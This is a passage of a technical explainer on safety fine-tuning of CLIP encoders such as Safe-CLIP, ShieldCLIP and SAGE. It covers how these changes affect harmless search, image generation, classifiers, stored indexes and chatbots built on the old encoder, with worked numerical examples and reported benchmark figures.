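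They also had LLaVA describe harmless photographs from NoCaps that show objects that COCO doesn't cover. BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human descriptions, was 15.9 with the original encoder, 15.0 with the control, 14.6 with SafeR-CLIP and 13.9 with Safe-CLIP. Fine-tuning on safe data therefore accounts for a little under half of Safe-CLIP's loss and most of SafeR-CLIP's.

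### When a harmless query finds an unsafe match

A safety change can also make an encoder less safe on harmless inputs. D'Incà and colleagues found this problem in Safe-CLIP using two-candidate comparisons, which are part of a set of scores called SafeGround.

Each ViSU quadruplet provides four such comparisons, one for each caption and image. The table shows them for the gun and cake example, using invented similarities. A score of 1 means the safe candidate is closer.

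| Query | Safe and unsafe candidates | Original encoder | After redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake caption | cake photograph, gun picture | 0.30 > 0.14, score 1 | 0.29 < 0.30, score 0 |
| cake photograph | cake caption, gun caption | 0.30 > 0.12, score 1 | 0.29 > 0.28, score 1 |
| gun caption | cake photograph, gun picture | 0.12 < 0.28, score 0 | 0.28 > 0.27, score 1 |
| gun picture | cake caption, gun caption | 0.14 < 0.28, score 0 | 0.30 > 0.27, score 1 |

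In this example, redirection has made all four similarities nearly equal. Both unsafe queries now retrieve the safe candidate, but the harmless cake caption has become slightly closer to the gun picture. Across the ViSU test set, Safe-CLIP scored the safe image higher for 50.1% of harmless captions, compared with 73.1% for the original CLIP.

Some of these errors would not expose a user to anything harmful, because annotators judged only about three quarters of ViSU's supposedly unsafe images to be unsafe. Even when the image is harmless, the encoder has usually chosen the wrong picture, since the caption was written for the photograph.

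SafeGround also combines the scores, by counting how often an encoder passes several comparisons for the same quadruplet:

| Comparisons passed | Original CLIP | UWM | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| both harmless queries | 67.5% | 67.8% | 45.9% |
| both unsafe queries | 1.7% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| all four | 1.2% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

UWM did slightly better than the original encoder on harmless queries, while Safe-CLIP did much worse. Safe-CLIP passed all four comparisons together most often, but its score of 6.4% is still very low. To pass all four, an encoder must give the cake caption and cake photograph the highest of the four similarities, and the gun caption and gun picture the lowest. Two of the 24 possible orderings meet this condition, so an encoder with random similarities would pass 8.3% of the time.

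### The trade-off between safety and image quality

Changed encoders also affect the images a generator makes from harmless prompts. The ShieldCLIP paper measured this on 30,000 samples from COCO. Stable Diffusion v1.4 had an FID of 14.7 with the original encoder, 15.7 with Safe-CLIP, 17.8 with ShieldCLIP and 25.4 with SafeR-CLIP. Stable Diffusion XL's FID rose from 13.0 to 16.5 with Safe-CLIP and to 17.4 with ShieldCLIP.

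This is almost the reverse of the ranking by zero-shot accuracy, where Safe-CLIP did worst, so a developer can't use one measure to predict the other. The ranking by CLIPScore is less clear. On the COCO samples, SafeR-CLIP scored 0.228 and Safe-CLIP 0.259. On PartiPrompts, a more varied collection of 1,644 harmless prompts, Yousaf and colleagues found SafeR-CLIP slightly ahead, at 0.234 to 0.231, but they did not report a score for the original encoder.

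How much worse ShieldCLIP does on harmless inputs depends on the weights of its loss terms, and Poppi and colleagues compared five sets of weights. The last column of the table gives the weights for preservation, cosine redirection, $L_{\text{mix}}$ and $L_{\text{coh}}$, in that order. The harmful rates come from ViSUv2, and the two quality measures from harmless COCO prompts.

| Setting | FID | CLIPScore | Harmful images generated | Harmful results, caption search | Harmful results, image search | Weights |
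|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 14.7 | 0.266 | 25.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | none |
| High preservation | 15.1 | 0.258 | 3.3% | 34.5% | 18.9% | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Medium preservation | 15.5 | 0.255 | 2.4% | 33.9% | 11.4% | 0.25, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25 |
| Final ShieldCLIP | 17.8 | 0.255 | 1.0% | 20.8% | 3.5% | 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Medium redirection | 18.1 | 0.244 | 0.8% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 0.1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 |
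| High redirection | 19.6 | 0.241 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 1.5% | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |

Most of the safety gain in image generation comes with very little loss of quality. The high-preservation setting removed 87% of the harmful images and worsened the FID by only 0.4. It also beat Safe-CLIP on both measures, which had a harmful rate of 6.1% on the same prompts and an FID of 15.7. Moving from high preservation to high redirection removed only another 2.6 percentage points of harmful images but worsened the FID by a further 4.5.

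Search benefits more from strong redirection. Changing the setting from high preservation to high redirection cut the rate of harmful results from 18.9% to 1.5% for image search and from 34.5% to 8.2% for caption search. The developer of an image generator might therefore prefer the high-preservation setting and the operator of a search engine one of the others, but if both use the same encoder, they have to accept the same setting.

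The quality figures probably understate how much the encoder loses. They come from COCO, which also supplied most of ShieldCLIP's training captions. FID compares the statistics of whole collections of images, so it can miss a picture that leaves out something named in its prompt. Poppi and colleagues did not measure zero-shot accuracy at the different settings, so the sweep doesn't show whether the high-preservation version would also recognise food better.

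## Why does the damage reach concepts that nobody meant to change?

Safe-CLIP became much worse at recognizing flowers and satellite images, although nobody trained it to do so. An encoder uses largely the same weights for every subject, so training that moves the embedding of a gun also affects how it represents tables, children and metal objects.

Shared weights make some damage likely, but they don't explain why some methods cause more than others. Researchers have proposed that training may push unsafe inputs away from good safe matches, pull them towards poor ones, or squeeze harmless prompts together.

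### Good matches that the loss pushes away

For each unsafe image, Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss treats one safe caption as right and every other safe caption in the batch as wrong. A "wrong" caption that suits the image is a false negative. Yousaf and colleagues attribute part of Safe-CLIP's lost accuracy to false negatives.

Suppose the picture of a gun on a table next to a child has a similarity of 0.30 to its assigned caption, about a cake, and 0.32 to another caption in the batch, about a child at a table (invented numbers). At a temperature of 0.07, the loss gives the assigned caption a probability of

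$$\frac{e^{0.30/0.07}}{e^{0.30/0.07}+e^{0.32/0.07}}=\frac{72.7}{72.7+96.7}\approx 43\%$$

and the better caption 57%. The loss is $-\log 0.43$, or about 0.85. Its slopes show how hard training pulls on each similarity:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{assigned}}}=-\frac{1-0.43}{0.07}\approx-8.2\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{better}}}=\frac{0.57}{0.07}\approx 8.2$$

Training therefore pushes the picture away from the better caption exactly as hard as it pulls the picture towards the cake caption. The push away from each caption is proportional to the probability that the loss gives it, so it is strongest for the alternatives that best match the picture. If the batch also held a caption about a parked train, with a similarity of 0.10, the push away from that caption would be about 23 times weaker.

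A frozen text encoder embeds the safe captions, so their embeddings stay fixed and only the image encoder changes. It can lower an image's similarity to "a child at a table" by representing children and tables less clearly. Harmless family photographs pass through the same weights, so this change can affect them too.

SafeR-CLIP's replacement loss, which never uses safe captions as negatives, recovered 4.2 of the 15.1 points of zero-shot accuracy lost to redirection. But the new loss also has a temperature of 1, so its slope never exceeds 1, compared with 8.2 in the example. Some of the gain may therefore come from weaker redirection. This can't explain all of it, because searches with unsafe captions returned the right safe image almost twice as often as before. For unsafe images, though, the rate fell slightly, from 23.8% to 22.1%. A cleaner test would keep the old loss and remove only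 the false negatives from each batch.

### Safe targets that match badly

In one ViSU pair, the unsafe caption describes robbers breaking into a house, and the safe caption describes baseball players crossing a field. To match the safe caption, the encoder has to drop the house along with the crime.

When Yousaf and colleagues switched to the nearest safe caption, accuracy rose by another 2.2 points. In a second test, they used the nearest target only in the losses that compare captions with images, and kept the original partners in the losses that compare captions with captions and images with images. Accuracy was 58.2%, 2 points below the full method's 60.2%. The exact choice among good targets mattered less. Averaging the two nearest gave 59.6%, averaging the three nearest gave 59.9%, and choosing the nearest with a different model, JINA-CLIP, gave 59.0%.

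Sorting the training pairs from easy to hard added the last 1.6 points. Together, the three changes recovered 8.0 of the 15.1 points, so false negatives and bad targets explain at most about half of the damage from redirection. The split between them is rough, because each gain depends on the order of the changes and comes from a single random seed.

ShieldCLIP corrects a related fault, in which training redirects pictures that were already harmless. Poppi and colleagues measured how ignoring their separate safety labels affects harmful outputs, but not how it affects accuracy on harmless inputs, so it is unknown how much of the damage this fault causes.

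### How harmless prompts bunch together

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (July 2026), by several of the SafeR-CLIP researchers, proposes a third cause, called semantic collapse, in which harmless prompts move closer together in the embedding space after a safety change and acquire different neighbours. In the paper's illustration, "Three golden retrievers" starts out close to "Three dogs" and far from a prompt about a cat. After the change, the cat prompt is one of its neighbours.

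To measure the first effect, they scale the embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_B$ of $B$ harmless prompts to length 1 and compute their average squared distance from their mean $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2\qquad R=\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{old}}}$$

$S$ is the spread, and a spread ratio $R$ below 1 means that the prompts have contracted.

A preservation loss can easily miss this. Take three prompts whose embeddings are unit vectors in a plane, at −60, 0 and 60 degrees, and suppose that training moves them to −45, 0 and 45 degrees. The outer two have each turned by 15 degrees, so the average cosine similarity between new and old positions is

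$$\frac{\cos 15^\circ+\cos 0^\circ+\cos 15^\circ}{3}\approx 0.98$$

A loss that compares each prompt with its own old position is only 0.02 above its minimum. For unit vectors the spread is $1-\lVert\bar z\rVert^2$, and it changes much more:

$$S_{\text{old}}=1-\left(\frac{0.5+1+0.5}{3}\right)^2\approx 0.556\qquad S_{\text{new}}=1-\left(\frac{0.707+1+0.707}{3}\right)^2\approx 0.352$$

The spread has fallen by 37%. If all three vectors had instead turned by 15 degrees in the same direction, their spread and the distances between them would have stayed the same, but their average similarity to the old vectors would have been lower, at 0.97. The preservation loss therefore penalises this rotation more than the collapse. The rotation should be penalised, because a generator trained on the old vectors could not use rotated ones, but the collapse barely increases the loss.

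The second measure compares each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after the change. If $N_i^{\text{old}}$ and $N_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two sets of $K$ nearest prompts, the overlap is

$$J_i=\frac{|N_i^{\text{old}}\cap N_i^{\text{new}}|}{|N_i^{\text{old}}\cup N_i^{\text{new}}|}$$

A prompt that keeps three of its five neighbours has an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43, because the two sets together contain seven different prompts. DES averaged 0.52 and AdvUnlearn 0.50, so prompts kept roughly two thirds of their neighbours. The spread ratio was 0.80 for DES and about 0.72 for AdvUnlearn.

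### Why coarse measures miss the damage

The researchers used TIFA to test whether this affects generated images. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about the objects, colours, numbers, materials and positions that the prompts mention. A model that accepts images answers the questions about each generated image, and the score is the percentage it answers correctly.

The table compares ten versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4. RECE, STEREO and MACE edit the U-Net, which draws the image, and SLD steers the drawing process without retraining. SAGE is the researchers' own method. CLIPScore is multiplied by 100, and the last column averages results over five sets of unsafe or adversarial prompts.

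| Method | Part changed | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | text encoder | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |
| RECE | U-Net | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 18.1% |
| SLD | drawing process | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | text encoder | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | U-Net | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 0.4% |
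| MACE | U-Net | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | text encoder | 60.7 | 22.4 | 32.3 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 38.1% |

DES's TIFA score fell by 4.7 points, and on questions about food it fell by 13.0, from 84.1 to 71.1. The older measures show almost no damage. Its FID is better than the original's, and its CLIPScore is only one point lower.

FID does not use the prompt, so a generator that draws two well-drawn vases instead of three can still score well. CLIPScore does use the prompt, but it measures only overall similarity, and CLIP itself is poor at counting. In one example, the changed model left out a yellow beak that the prompt had asked for, and its picture still got a higher CLIPScore than the correct one. DES's CLIPScore was about 0.30 in every TIFA category, including food.

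CLIPScore is less misleading for comparisons between methods. It ranks all ten versions in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES. But its range is narrow, so a one-point drop looks negligible, even though in this table it corresponds to a loss of roughly two to five points on TIFA. FID is a worse guide, since it ranks AdvUnlearn above SLD even though SLD scored almost 11 points higher on TIFA.

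The damage grows as prompts become more detailed. On another test, GenEval, AdvUnlearn drew a single requested object 96.3% of the time, close to the original's 98.1%. With two requested objects, it succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the original. On 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, DES scored 44.5 and the original 56.1, a relative loss of 21%, compared with 6% on TIFA.

The figures for Safe-CLIP may overstate the damage. The ShieldCLIP paper reports an FID of 15.7 for it in the same generator, less than half the table's figure. The version in the table follows the training recipe from the SafeR-CLIP paper, which differs from the published one. *The Illusion of High Utility* also reports a CLIPScore of 25.7 for Safe-CLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has the same text encoder, so it may have tested two different versions of Safe-CLIP.

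### Does the collapse cause the errors?

Within DES, the categories that contracted most also lost the most on TIFA. Loss correlates with spread ratio at −0.86 and with neighbour overlap at −0.90. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68.

These correlations do not prove causation. They come from 11 categories and one method, and two of the categories, food and materials, probably account for much of the pattern. They lost 13.0 and 9.1 points, while the others lost between 1.2 and 6.2. DES may also have changed the encoder more for some subjects than for others, which would affect the spread, the neighbours and the pictures at once, even if the spread caused none of the damage.

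These errors can also occur without collapse. MACE and STEREO do not change the text encoder, so prompts keep their original embeddings, but the two methods' TIFA scores still fell by 13.7 and 6.4 points, respectively.

Better evidence comes from preventing the collapse and checking whether the errors disappear. This is what SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) does. It trains the text encoder with DES's own losses and adds two more. The first penalises any loss of spread:

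$$L_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\;S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{new}})$$

In the example with three vectors, this loss is 0.20, about nine times the preservation loss of 0.02. It penalises contraction but not expansion. A version that penalised both let through 2.4% of attacks, compared with 1.1%.

The second loss protects local structure. For each harmless prompt, SAGE finds the 15 nearest prompts under the original encoder. Let $P$ be the set of all these pairs, and let $\hat s_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat s_{\text{new}}$ be their cosine similarities before and after the change, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

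$$L_{\text{local}}=1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\hat s_{\text{new}}(i,j)\,\hat s_{\text{old}}(i,j)$$

The average on the right is the correlation between old and new similarities, so the loss is zero when the pattern is intact. It is also zero after a uniform contraction. In the example, the similarities of the three pairs change from 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.71, 0.71 and 0, which are perfectly correlated with the old ones. SAGE therefore also needs the spread loss.

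Restoring the old neighbourhoods can also restore the unsafe content, because even harmless prompts are somewhat similar to the word "nudity". SAGE reduces this risk by adding the original embedding of "nudity" to each new embedding before computing the local loss. Without this step, average attack success rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and success on the Ring-A-Bell prompts rose from 2.8% to 14.0%.

With both losses, the spread ratio rose to 0.96 and the neighbour overlap to 0.63. The TIFA score recovered from 71.6 to 75.4, and the food score from 71.1 to 83.5, almost back to the original. On average, 1.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% for DES. The spread loss alone gave a TIFA score of 74.5. The local loss alone gave 76.0, higher than both losses together, but 1.7% of attacks succeeded. An attack that adapts to the model succeeded in 1.3% to 2.3% of attempts, depending on the classifier.

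This is good evidence that the geometry matters, although both losses also keep the encoder closer to the original in general. A stricter test would be to strengthen DES's ordinary preservation loss until it kept the encoder just as close, then compare the TIFA scores.

The near-complete recovery applies to nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4. In version 2.1, SAGE lost 3.4 points on TIFA, and 12.2% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers extended SAGE to violence, hate and other themes in version 1.5, CLIPScore fell from 26.5 for the original model to 24.9, while DES scored 24.7. They did not report a TIFA score for that version.

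### What happens without contrastive losses

Removing contrastive losses would avoid false negatives, but the version of ShieldCLIP with only cosine losses did very badly on ordinary prompts. Its FID was 80.3, compared with 17.8 for the full method, and its CLIPScore was 0.096, compared with 0.255. It returned harmful images for 0% of unsafe captions, but harmful captions for 100% of unsafe images.

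Rates of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that the ranking had stopped depending on the query. If every harmful caption is slightly closer to all images than any harmless caption is, every image will return a harmful caption. Small errors in position can cause this because CLIP matches images to text by small differences in similarity. An embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to its old position has turned by about 11 degrees. If its similarity to a caption used to be 0.26, the new value could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.45, a range much wider than the 0.02 gap between "dog" and "cat" in the earlier example.

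Contrastive losses prevent this because they compare each item with others. But they do harm when they treat good matches as negatives. SafeR-CLIP therefore replaces them for redirection and keeps them for preservation. Using only cosine losses is not always so destructive, though. DES uses them for both redirection and preservation, and lost far less.

### Why related concepts suffer most

Studies show that erasing a concept from an image generator can also damage similar concepts. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased everyday concepts such as "cat" from Stable Diffusion and then asked for similar ones, such as a tiger. After erasure with AdvUnlearn, a CLIP classifier recognised the similar object in 64.3% of images, down from 85.0%. When they erased one painter's style, the rate for similar painters fell from 69.0% to 27.4%. With UCE, which edits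 the U-Net, the classifier recognised similar objects in 82.7% of images, but the erased object still appeared in 41.8%, compared with 8.7% for AdvUnlearn.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts, such as "small red metallic chair". With AdvUnlearn, accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from 92.2% to 54.9%. All six methods reduced accuracy more for concepts whose CLIP text embeddings were closer to that of the erased concept.

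Five of those methods change the U-Net and leave the text encoder unchanged. This may explain how MACE and STEREO lose accuracy without any collapse in the embedding space. The U-Net takes the encoder's vectors as input, so a change in its response to one vector probably carries over to similar vectors.

Closeness in the embedding space doesn't always follow human categories. *CRCE* (2025) reports that erasing "cat" can affect "dog" while "Siamese cat" resists erasure. Saha and colleagues found that after they erased a broad class such as "vehicle", its members still appeared more than 80% of the time in six categories. Properties of the erased object can also end up on its neighbours. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

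Training on pictures may cause another kind of unintended damage. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure with reference images can suppress unrelated things that share the target's shape or pose. Safe-CLIP and its successors also train on unsafe pictures, so they may carry the same risk.

Amara and colleagues tried to limit the damage from erasing "cat" by training the model to preserve other concepts. Preserving houses, elephants and boats did not prevent the damage to related animals, such as tigers and panthers. Adding those animals to the preserved concepts partly restored them, though some distortions remained. But as the researchers protected more cat-like animals, cats gradually reappeared in the images. Cats and tigers share many visual features, so training that preserves one also helps to preserve the other.

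## What happens to components built for the old encoder?

After a safety change, components fitted to the old encoder receive vectors from a different distribution (a distribution shift). Developers can repair a component by refitting it if the new vectors still carry the information it needs in a slightly different form, but refitting can't recover information that the encoder no longer represents.

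### Trained classifiers and fixed thresholds

A linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gives an input $x$ the score $w\cdot f_0(x)+b$, where $f_0$ is the old encoder, and the sign of the score determines the label. A new encoder $f$ changes the score by

$$w\cdot\big(f(x)-f_0(x)\big)$$

A small change to an embedding along a linear classifier's weight vector $w$ can flip the label, while even a large change at right angles to $w$ has no effect on it. Preservation losses penalise movement in both directions equally, because they are calculated without reference to the classifiers that other developers have trained.

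The developer can repair the classifier by embedding the labelled examples again with the new encoder and refitting the weights. This takes little compute, but it requires the original images or texts, so a developer who stored only the embeddings can't do it. It is unclear how much accuracy refitting would recover. Safe-CLIP, for example, lost 33 points of zero-shot accuracy on satellite images. A refitted classifier would work well if the image embeddings still separate forests from rivers but no longer line up with the class names, and poorly if the embeddings no longer distinguish the two.

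Fixed thresholds can fail even when the encoder still ranks everything correctly. Suppose a photo app adds a picture to the "beach" album when its similarity to "a photo of a beach" is at least 0.25. The table shows invented similarities before and after a safety change:

| Photograph | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| beach at noon | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| beach at dusk | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| beach with volleyball players | 0.26 | 0.23 |
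| lake with a jetty | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| car park | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The album contains all three beaches with the old encoder, but only the first with the new one. A search for "beach" would return the pictures in the same order as before, so a test of search quality would not reveal the problem. The developer can fix it by recalibrating, which means checking a labelled sample and lowering the threshold to 0.22. But if the lake's similarity had risen to 0.235, no threshold could separate it from the volleyball players.

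Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proved a limit on how far such scores can move when only the image encoder changes:

$$\big|\cos(\mathcal V(x),\mathcal T_0(t))-\cos(\mathcal V_0(x),\mathcal T_0(t))\big|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\lVert\mathcal V_0(x)\rVert},\frac{2}{\lVert\mathcal V(x)\rVert}\right)\lVert\mathcal V(x)-\mathcal V_0(x)\rVert$$

For embeddings of length 1, the score changes by at most twice the distance the image's embedding moves. Guaranteeing a change below 0.01 would therefore require a cosine similarity of about 0.99999 between the image's old and new embeddings.

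Most movements do less harm than this worst case. An embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to its old position has moved by 0.2, and in CLIP's 768 dimensions a random movement of that size typically changes a score by about 0.007. But the losses used in safety training pull embeddings towards particular captions and images, so the movement isn't random and developers have to measure the change in scores on their own data.

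### Frozen generators and chatbots

Safe-CLIP's losses compare final embeddings, but many systems read other vectors from the encoder:

| System | What it reads | Do the losses act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image search | final embeddings | yes |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 77 token vectors from the text encoder's last layer | indirectly; the final embedding is computed from one of them |
| Stable Diffusion XL | token vectors from the next-to-last layer of two text encoders, and the larger encoder's final embedding | only on the final embedding |
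| LLaVA | patch vectors from the image encoder's next-to-last layer | indirectly |

Retraining can also change the lengths of an encoder's embeddings, which affects chatbots that take them as input. Schlarmann and colleagues criticise TeCoA, an earlier method for making CLIP robust, because its loss uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length, so training can alter the lengths arbitrarily. The preservation losses of Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP don't constrain length either.

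Frozen systems still work with Safe-CLIP, but somewhat less well. When Poppi and colleagues generated images from 30,000 web captions with Stable Diffusion v1.4, the FID worsened from 20.1 to 21.9. The loss was larger in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5, where accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.8% on POPE, from 54.8% to 50.4% on questions about diagrams, and from 35.1% to 33.1% on MMMU. Its perception score on MME fell by 16%. Retraining the projector might recover part of this loss, but it could also weaken the safety change.

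Changing the encoder can also make another safety measure less effective. SLD steers images away from a list of unsafe concepts, which it encodes with the generator's text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the strong version of SLD lowered the rate of harmful images from I2P prompts to 12.4%. Adding Safe-CLIP raised that rate to 16.6%, and raised the rate for sexual prompts from 5.6% to 11.8%. This is probably because Safe-CLIP gives the listed concepts harmless embeddings, so SLD no longer has the right direction to steer away from. On ViSU prompts, however, the combination produced fewer harmful images than SLD alone (2.6% against 8.0%).

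### Stored search indexes

A search engine operator can recompute the whole index with the changed encoder, or keep the old index and use the changed encoder only for new queries. Safe-CLIP is unusually well suited to the second option because each of its training losses compares an embedding from a new encoder with one from a frozen original. Searching old image embeddings with the new text encoder is therefore close to what the encoder was trained on.

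Keeping the old index might prevent one of Safe-CLIP's side effects, in which searches with harmless captions return unsafe pictures more often. In an old index, the picture of the gun would stay where it was, and a search with the cake caption should still return the cake. An operator would have to test this and keep encoding newly uploaded pictures with the old image encoder, because otherwise the system would treat unsafe pictures differently depending on when they were uploaded.

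Recomputing the vectors gives a consistent index, but Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, estimates that a billion items would take three to six weeks on one graphics processor. Recomputing is impossible if the operator has deleted the original pictures. Large search engines also store a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours, and the operator has to rebuild or repair that graph for the new vectors. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes a way to keep the old links and search again only around the items whose links no longer fit.

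Researchers have studied these problems mostly for ordinary upgrades, where the new encoder is simply better. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) introduced training a new model to search a gallery of old embeddings without re-encoding the gallery ("backfilling"). Jang and Lim (2024), in *Towards Cross-modal Backward-compatible Representation Learning for Vision-Language Models*, extended this to models like CLIP. According to *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023), models that have to stay compatible with imperfect old embeddings become worse at telling items apart. The preservation losses in safety training also serve to maintain compatibility, and they have a similar drawback.

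### Adapters between old and new embeddings

An adapter is a small function $g$ that converts new embeddings into old ones, so that an operator can keep the index without special training of the encoder. Vejendla fits it to a sample of $n$ items $d_i$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert g(f(d_i))-f_0(d_i)\rVert^2$$

The sample contains about 20,000 items, and the adapter can be a rotation, another linear map or a small neural network. In an upgrade from a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to the larger ViT-L/14, the neural network adapter recovered 97.8% of the recall that full re-encoding would give.

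This objective is wrong for a safety change because a perfect adapter would give an unsafe caption its old, unsafe embedding and so undo the redirection. More generally, Yang, Liu and Zhao (2026) point out in *VIBRA* that a perfect adapter reproduces the old model's ranking, including its errors. An operator could fit the adapter to harmless items only, but the objective would then not constrain how it maps unsafe ones.

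Adapters also look less impressive in later tests. For the same CLIP upgrade, VIBRA compares how often the right caption came first for an image:

| Test set | Old model throughout | Drift-Adapter | VIBRA | New model, gallery re-encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | 40.7% | 42.4% | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| COCO | 28.6% | 29.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| NoCaps | 71.2% | 67.4% | 76.1% | 73.4% |

Drift-Adapter was close to the old model on two sets and worse on the third. Vejendla counted the new model's own nearest neighbours as correct, whereas VIBRA uses captions that people wrote for each picture. VIBRA's gallery also contains text instead of images.

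VIBRA does better because it trains the new encoder to find the relevant items instead of copying the old embeddings. Its training target combines the old encoder, the new one and a third. Using this target for a safety change would be risky, since the old and third encoders would probably bring back the unsafe matches.

In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been comparing adapters with the wrong baseline. An adapter that recovers 95% of the new model's recall is useless if the old model already achieves 96% of it. They tested five kinds of adapter on 15 upgrades of text and code encoders, and on 14 of them even the best adapter did worse than keeping the old model. The exception was an upgrade between two models of the same family, where adapters improved recall by at most 0.0044.

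Zhao and colleagues also tested a method in which the old index proposes a "window" of candidates for each query, and the new model encodes and reorders them. This spreads the cost of re-encoding over time. With $N$ documents and windows of $K$, the expected share of the collection that the system has encoded after $m$ queries is at most

$$1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^m$$

For a million documents, 6,980 queries and windows of 50 documents, the limit is 29.5% of the documents. The measured share was lower, at 25% to 27%, because popular documents appear in many windows. An operator who wants to retire the old index still has to encode the rest eventually.

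The method suits quality upgrades better than safety changes. If the old encoder retrieves the candidates for an unsafe query, most of the 50 may be unsafe, and the new encoder can only reorder them. For a safety-tuned encoder, searching the old index directly with the new query embeddings is probably better, provided that training kept the two compatible.

### Robust encoders as a second test of drop-in replacement

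Robustness training poses the same problem of replacing an encoder without retraining the rest. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, protects the image encoder against attackers who change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\mathcal V(z)-\mathcal V_0(x)\rVert^2$$

For each image $x$, the training program spends ten steps searching for the altered version $z$ whose embedding moves furthest. It then updates the encoder to bring that embedding back to the original embedding of $x$. The unaltered image is one of the allowed versions, so the same loss preserves the embeddings of unaltered images, including their lengths. FARE needs no labels or captions, and training took about 0.2% of the computation that OpenAI used to train CLIP.

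Schlarmann and colleagues put the encoders into two chatbots, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, without retraining anything else. The chatbot scores average two captioning tests and two question-answering tests, and the zero-shot figures average 13 datasets:

| Image encoder | LLaVA-1.5, ordinary images | LLaVA-1.5, attacked at 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, ordinary images | Zero-shot accuracy, ordinary images |
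|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 73.1% |
| FARE, $\varepsilon=2/255$ | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 67.0% |
| FARE, $\varepsilon=4/255$ | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 61.1% |
| TeCoA, $\varepsilon=4/255$ | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 54.2% |

FARE is a much better drop-in replacement than TeCoA, as expected from its aim of preserving the original embeddings. But at the stronger setting, the same FARE encoder still lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on ordinary images by 15% and OpenFlamingo's by 10%. Scores fell most on questions about writing in pictures, where LLaVA's dropped from 37.1 to 27.6.

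FARE's accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, a larger drop than Safe-CLIP's. The two methods have different aims, and FARE was fine-tuned on ImageNet while Safe-CLIP was fine-tuned mostly on COCO scenes. The drop in both suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow range of images is partly to blame, whatever the safety goal.

In exchange, FARE stopped a serious attack. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images almost invisibly to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as a link to a malicious website. This worked in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the stronger FARE encoder. But FARE doesn't make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. When the picture was unaltered, LLaVA complied with 13 of 40 harmful prompts using FARE and 12 using the original encoder.

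Later work has extended FARE and tried to reduce the performance it loses on ordinary inputs. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies the same idea to CLIP's text encoder and combines it with FARE's image encoder, with little loss on ordinary inputs. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that robustness builds up unevenly across the network's layers, and uses this to lose less accuracy on ordinary images. The trade-off persists, however. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a robust encoder raised LLaVA's average captioning score under attack at 4/255 from 9.6 to 55.0, but lowered its score on ordinary images from 100.3 to 87.6. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) still used LLaVA-1.5 for its drop-in test, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to current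 chatbots.

### Systems with other encoders, or more than one

A changed encoder fits only systems built on the exact encoder it was made from, and not all versions of LLaVA use the same one. The standard version uses ViT-L/14@336, a variant of CLIP for larger images, so Poppi and colleagues chose an unusual version for ShieldCLIP. For Safe-CLIP, they trained a separate encoder for that variant and another for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

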